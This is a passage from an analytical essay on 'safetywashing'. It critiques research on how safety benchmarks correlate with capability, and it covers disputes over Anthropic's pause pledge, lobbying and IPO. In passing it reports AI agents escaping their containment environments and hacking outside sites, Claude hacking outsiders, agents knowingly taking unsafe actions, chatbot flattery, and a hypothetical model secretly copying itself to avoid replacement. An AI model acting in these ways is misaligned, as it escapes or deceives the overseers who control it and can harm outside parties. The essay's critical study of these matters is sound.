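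Only the second of the three causes is much like greenwashing by a company. Association and grant-seeking don't require dishonesty, and Scholl had predicted something like the grant-seeking. Ren and colleagues describe the causes but don't measure how common each one is.

Ren and colleagues give one example from a named company. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may guess from a stereotype. In the other kind, the answer is in the text, so the model mainly needs to read carefully. BBQ includes these easier questions as a comparison, and results on them had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these results as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, which is fair. It is a clear case of a misleading safety claim, but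 it doesn't show that anyone at Google DeepMind knew the claim was misleading.

### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation shows that a company *could* use a benchmark to safetywash. To show that it did, a critic would have to find the company's claim and check whether the improvement came from anything besides added ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report the abilities of AI models, calls the 2024 paper the work closest to its own and describes it as an audit of the difference between safety claims and the evidence for them. That description slightly overstates the paper's scope, because Ren and colleagues audited the benchmarks but did not systematically collect claims that people had made with them.

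A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If a model gives doctors false information, patients can die, however closely truthfulness follows capability. Ren and colleagues would reply that researchers should leave such problems to future models. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary for an online forum about alignment, advises readers to focus on safety problems "that aren't solved with scale". This is sensible advice about where to spend additional research time, but a rising score may still level off too low. Model E is the best of the five in the example, and 30% of its answers are untruthful.

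The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample and how they were trained. If the makers of model C teach it to stop repeating myths, its truthful answers might rise from 50% to 75% with no change in knowledge or maths. This would be real progress on safety, even though the benchmark's correlation was 90% beforehand. With the new model C in the table, the correlation would fall to 40%. In the real data, the correlation for jailbreaks written by people was −31.4% among chat models but −79.2% among base models, which have not had the same further training.

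It would therefore be wrong to dismiss a safety method because it did well on a "capabilities" benchmark. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can control for ability by holding the model constant, as in the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, but think researchers soon abandon such rules. They write that in image recognition research, an early measure of robustness corrected for general accuracy, but later work drifted to measures that didn't. They prefer benchmarks that control for ability by design.

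Ren and colleagues' treatment of GPQA is harder to accept. GPQA uses very difficult science questions so that researchers can study how people might get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A strong model will do well on these questions, but its score doesn't show whether a method helps a less knowledgeable person supervise it, which is what matters here. Ren and colleagues have a better case against researchers who raise the score and present that as progress in oversight.

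Low and negative correlations need just as careful interpretation. A benchmark that scored every model at random would have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. WMDP's strongly negative correlation is almost automatic, because a model gets a high safety score by answering questions wrongly. A developer can't improve that score by making a model more capable, but a tiny model that knows nothing will get a high one.

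Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, question whether ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI reveal much about behaviour. In both, a model responds to a short description. An *agent*, a model connected to tools that let it act, has to work from much messier information. They imagine a test in which a model is told it will be replaced tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent in that position might find the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it the question. Its answer on the test may be a poor guide to what it would do. They admit that their evidence is preliminary, but the argument applies whatever the correlation with capability, because MACHIAVELLI scores could be independent of general ability and still fail to predict harmful conduct.

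Ren and colleagues also draw a much broader conclusion, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. For several topics, they list plausible verbal arguments on both sides and show that these arguments did not predict the correlations. This is a good reason to measure benchmarks, but alignment theorists mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet. If current tests don't detect the dangers that concern these theorists, as Ren and colleagues suggest may be the case, the tests can't show whether the theory is right.

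The researchers were also judging some of their own work. Hendrycks had helped create ETHICS, which came out badly, and MACHIAVELLI, which came out well. So they did not simply approve all their own benchmarks, though it would be better if people with no stake in any of the benchmarks repeated the study.

The reference list includes Bostrom's early work on existential risk, cited for the idea of differential progress, but not Scholl's post or the critics of ethics washing.

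### Newer models and agents

The correlations from 2024 describe models that developers have since far surpassed. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and in a separate comparison OpenAI's GPT-4o was already well ahead of every model in the main analysis. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the sample was less varied than one might expect from 26 models.

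*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applied a similar test to benchmarks for AI agents. It covered newer systems and used different safety benchmarks, so it was not an exact replication. Among the first 21 models, capability correlated moderately with results on misalignment (0.45 in absolute value). The researchers then added 19 more models. The correlation was only 0.07 among the added models and 0.16 across all 40. A correlation found in about twenty models can evidently almost disappear when the sample doubles, so the 2024 figures may be unreliable too.

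The 2026 study's capability measures included GPQA, which oversight researchers had used and Ren and colleagues had reclassified as a measure of capability. Models with similar GPQA results had different safety scores depending on which organisation had made them. Within organisations, the correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero. This suggests that developers' choices can matter a good deal, although the comparison does not identify which choices. One older jailbreak benchmark was also no longer informative for many of the models, because 11 of the 22 tested on it refused every request.

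Other research on agents has produced findings closer to the negative correlations of 2024. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports preliminary signs from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, much as the chat models of 2024 had shown better moral knowledge but also more flattery.

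If danger grows with capability, a good safety benchmark should reflect that, so Ren and colleagues' advice to design benchmarks unrelated to capability could sometimes be wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon. GPT-2 is safer in this respect because it is less capable, not because of safety research.

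## How the charge has been used, 2023–2026

Two groups of critics now accuse AI companies of hiding behind safety, but they mean different things. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk say companies exaggerate how much they are doing to prevent a catastrophe. Scholars of AI ethics say talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI products already do.

### Two complaints about safety

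Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues made the researchers' complaint in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which describes safetywashing as overstating a commitment to safety, for example by advertising it while few employees do work that makes AI safer. Ren and colleagues later tested a related suspicion about research.

Campaigners have stretched the word further, making accusations that don't require anyone to have lied. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI. Her *Anthropic delenda est* accuses Anthropic of safetywashing for spreading the idea that a company can safely build superintelligence, as long as that company is Anthropic. She thinks this protects the whole industry, since many people won't oppose an industry that seems to include one responsible firm. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*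 (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira made a similar point. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but accused the company of "tractability washing", apparently meaning that it makes the problem look manageable by continuing to build AI.

Peter Asaro, who co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and teaches at The New School, speaks for the other group. In an essay excerpted by Public Seminar, he calls *longtermism* (here, a focus on the far-off consequences of AI) a form of "ethics washing". He argues that it leads people to discuss problems with little impact on current business instead of pressing ones such as discrimination. He gives the example of the ethics board that Google promised DeepMind. From the little that leaked, he infers that the board mainly considered superintelligence, although Google's main business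 was using people's data to target advertisements. He doubts that the board ever discussed the ethics of advertising.

Asaro is right about the irony, but doesn't show that the fear of superintelligence displaced any other concern. DeepMind's founders seem to have wanted the board because of that fear. Without the fear, Google would probably have had no board in 2014, rather than one that discussed advertising.

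Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the same complaint about current events in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). She said technology companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than mass surveillance or the environmental cost of data centres, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. The reply addresses the suspicion that Anthropic had only just discovered the subject, but not Shoker's point about which risks the regulation would cover.

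The two groups of critics can each suspect a company of using the other group's subject as a diversion. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, publishes a study showing that its chatbot has become less racist. *Beware safety-washing* describes calling such work "safety" as a safety-washing tactic. If Larkfield instead publishes a study of how AI might escape human control, Asaro could call that ethics washing.

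Some people make a third accusation, that the danger itself is a sales pitch. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Albergotti judged, from years of covering companies, that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". Sacks's accusation resembles the one that researchers made about GPT-2 in 2019, and both are weak because a company can believe a warning and still profit from it.

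### Counting words at OpenAI

The ethics scholars' complaint is partly about vocabulary, which researchers can count. Wilfley and colleagues, information scientists at the University of Illinois, collected 424 articles published between December 2015 and July 2025 in the news and research sections of OpenAI's website. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", and counted how often each group appeared each year. They also read the articles that used a form of the word "ethics".

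Only 16 of the 424 articles did, or 3.8%. Eleven used it once and the other five no more than three times. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only in his old job title at Uber. These are some of the yearly counts:

| Year | "safe" | "risk" | "ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
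| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 3 |

OpenAI's research papers and reports used the word more often. Wilfley and colleagues checked 180 of them and found it in 31 (17.2%), though most of those used it three times or fewer. Academic readers expect at least some mention of ethics, and OpenAI seems to have written to meet that expectation.

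Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and alignment. They argue that this favours technical staff and leaves out social scientists and the people AI affects. They also say they found "significant ethics washing".

The counts don't support that finding. OpenAI's website did not use the word "ethics" before 2019 and used it most in 2024, so the company had no earlier ethics vocabulary to abandon. Yet the paper says that OpenAI "increasingly omits" such language. The ratio of "safe" to "ethics" is weak evidence for this claim. It rose from 12 in 2021 to 98 in 2024, but it was already about 60 in 2019, and with one or two uses of "ethics" a year, a single extra article changes it a lot.

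The counts also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI wrote. Mentions of "safe" rose almost 29-fold between 2021 and 2024. If OpenAI published ten times as many words in 2024 as in 2021, "safe" became only about three times as common, and "ethics" became rarer even though its count rose from two to seven. Wilfley and colleagues don't give the yearly volume of text, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from OpenAI publishing more.

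The "ethics" figures contain a smaller inconsistency. They add up to 16 over all the years, which is the number of articles that used the word. But if eleven articles used it once and five used it two or three times, the total should be at least 21. The row may count articles, or only some forms of the word. Either way, "ethics" would still be very rare.

Even an exact word count would be weak evidence of what OpenAI meant. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. By 2024 it more often had its ordinary meaning. Wilfley and colleagues note this change and also report that much of the safety language of 2019 came from the name of Safety Gym. An article about racial bias can also discuss ethics throughout without using the word "ethics".

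The study's best evidence for washing may be how OpenAI labeled its articles. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", and only seven mentioned ethics in the text. This could mean that OpenAI claimed an interest in ethics that it didn't have, but a researcher would have to read the other 45 to see what they were about.

The finding also fits poorly with Wilfley and colleagues' description of ethics washing as the use of ethics for reputation rather than as a binding constraint. A company that hardly mentions ethics cannot easily use it to improve its reputation. OpenAI did talk constantly about safety, so a charge of safety-washing would fit the numbers better, but it would require comparing what OpenAI said with what it did. Wilfley and colleagues leave this comparison to future research.

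### Anthropic's pause pledge

Critics made that comparison in a dispute about Anthropic. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous, but it narrowed that promise on 24 February 2026. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reported that the company would no longer delay such development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

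Anthropic explained that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little headway in Washington. CP24 (2026) reported that the company also thought the old policy could hurt its ability to compete. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Hendrycks directs, covered the change in a newsletter item headed *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*. The item relayed the argument that a developer bound by such commitments would fall behind without reducing the overall risk much. It also described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

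Anthropic's argument makes sense for a single company, but the exception removes most of the pledge's value. Under the new policy, the promise to delay does not apply in the kind of close race that worried Bostrom, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the race is close. The company also said the new framework will change, so the framework would fail Wagner's test, which requires a stable list of standards.

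Critics in both groups objected, for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety regretted the loss of a promise about catastrophic risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said Anthropic's promises had always focused too much on catastrophe and neglected harm from existing technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. She thought Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, to show that it was open for business.

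If Khlaaf is right about the announcement, it was an odd sort of washing, because a company that publicly withdraws a promise narrows the gap between its claims and its conduct. The charge better fits the years before the announcement, when people may have joined Anthropic or invested in it partly because of a promise that the company gave up once it became expensive. That would be the second of Delmas and Burbano's routes into greenwashing.

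On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. That description was still partly true, since the pledge to slow down still applied to a company with a clear lead. But it would have reassured readers who had missed the news in February more than the policy warranted.

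### The draft bill

That autumn the press obtained a draft AI safety law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have replaced parts of state law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended it in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override the states only with a very strong federal standard. The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states, and he said Anthropic would revise the wording to protect more state powers. The draft also let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model.

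Mowshowitz did not think this standard was very strong. He wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than no federal law, given how much state law it would have displaced. As with Microsoft's lobbying on facial recognition, a company may sincerely want regulation and also prefer a version it can accept. The draft is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic wanted some regulation, but it reveals little about why Anthropic wanted this version. Cimino's promise to revise it suggests that at least some of the criticism was right.

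### What safety has cost the companies

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, put the bill on a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. They included the narrowed pause pledge, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, which it later retracted, Anthropic blamed misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", made after the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

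Amodei answered at length, and Mowshowitz reprinted the reply. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, but defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. Then he listed steps that he said had cost the company a lot of money or influence within the past year:

- Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.
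- It had a new class of model, Mythos, in February but did not release it generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months.
- It backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and supports limits on chip exports to China.
- It defied the US Defense Department in February. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the government had demanded that Anthropic remove some restrictions on the military's use of its models, and the legal battle was still going on in November.

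Such steps matter because a company that only wanted to look safe would have chosen cheaper ones. The biological filters are probably the best example, since customers complain about them and rivals profit. The chip limits are a weaker example because they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz thought the costs were substantial and that none of the decisions was a nefarious scheme, but said that other considerations had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. Amodei gave no figures for any of these costs. The Mythos delay also concerned a release, whereas the pledge Anthropic narrowed was about development.

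OpenAI could also point to a sacrifice. When the Associated Press asked in September 2026 what the companies had to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. It had also discussed a pause with other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A company that pauses risks falling behind its competitors, but OpenAI did not pause out of foresight alone. In the preceding months, agents from leading labs had escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into outside websites, and had interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways. A company whose systems have just done this has legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever it thinks about extinction. Still, OpenAI could have kept training and only promised to be more careful.

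All this is evidence of sincerity, which counts against critics who say that safety is just marketing. It is a much weaker answer to Elmore, who objects to Anthropic building superintelligence at all. Amodei's answer to that objection is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for everyone. Hoffman's 2017 objection, that another strong lab makes the rest hurry, applies here too, and strict filters are not evidence of which effect is larger.

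### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement contains all four parts of a washing charge, though it doesn't use the word "safetywashing". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the benefit could be very large.

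More than 80 people signed, including critics from both groups. Among them were Hendrycks; Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; and David Krueger, who had co-written the 2020 report on existential safety. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, and Émile Torres, an outspoken opponent of longtermism, also signed. Thomas Metzinger, who had accused industry of ethics washing in 2019, signed this accusation about safety seven years later. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, an article for The Next Web, that the list also includes accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded their movement online under the name Beff Jezos, is unlikely to object that Anthropic is moving too quickly, so he and Soares presumably read the sentence about "safety branding" differently.

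The evidence for the individual accusations varies. The pause pledge is on record, but the statement is wrong to say that Anthropic weakened it "quietly", because the company announced the change on its own blog and newspapers reported it within days. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), complains of a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. There is documentary evidence for this. Mint reported that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, told The National that Anthropic warned of extinction in public but boasted about self-improvement "in private". However, a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission is not private, and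 investors could read both the warning and the boast.

A technology can also be both profitable and dangerous. The better question for Anthropic is why it would speed up one it thinks could escape human control. Its published answer is again that safety requires being at the frontier. The company did not immediately respond to The National.

The lobbying accusation is the hardest to assess. Mint reported the Center's claim that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Amodei gives almost the opposite account of SB 53, saying that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Both could be right if they are talking about different bills or clauses. Letters to legislators or marked-up drafts could settle the dispute.

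### "Us-washing"

The statement criticises only Anthropic, although it acknowledges that the company's rivals are in the same race. In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, had warned that criticism of AI can itself become a way of avoiding responsibility. He compares ethics washing to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. People engage in "us-washing", a term he thinks he invented, when they describe AI as bad and themselves as its innocent victims. He likens this to scapegoating, in which a community loads its own faults onto an animal and comes away feeling pure.

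His example is a notice he once saw taped to the back of a railway station cash register, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who order one another to smile should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that offer condolences. He also holds consumers responsible. In his view, blaming only greedy producers would be us-washing again, because consumers had learned to treat other people as a means of gratification long before chatbots.

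Harcourt is right that demand matters. A chatbot trained on human feedback may have learned to flatter partly from the people who judged its answers. But it is easier to hold customers partly responsible for a product they like than for a company's broken promise. Anthropic's customers did not write the pause pledge, and nobody has suggested that they asked the company to narrow it.
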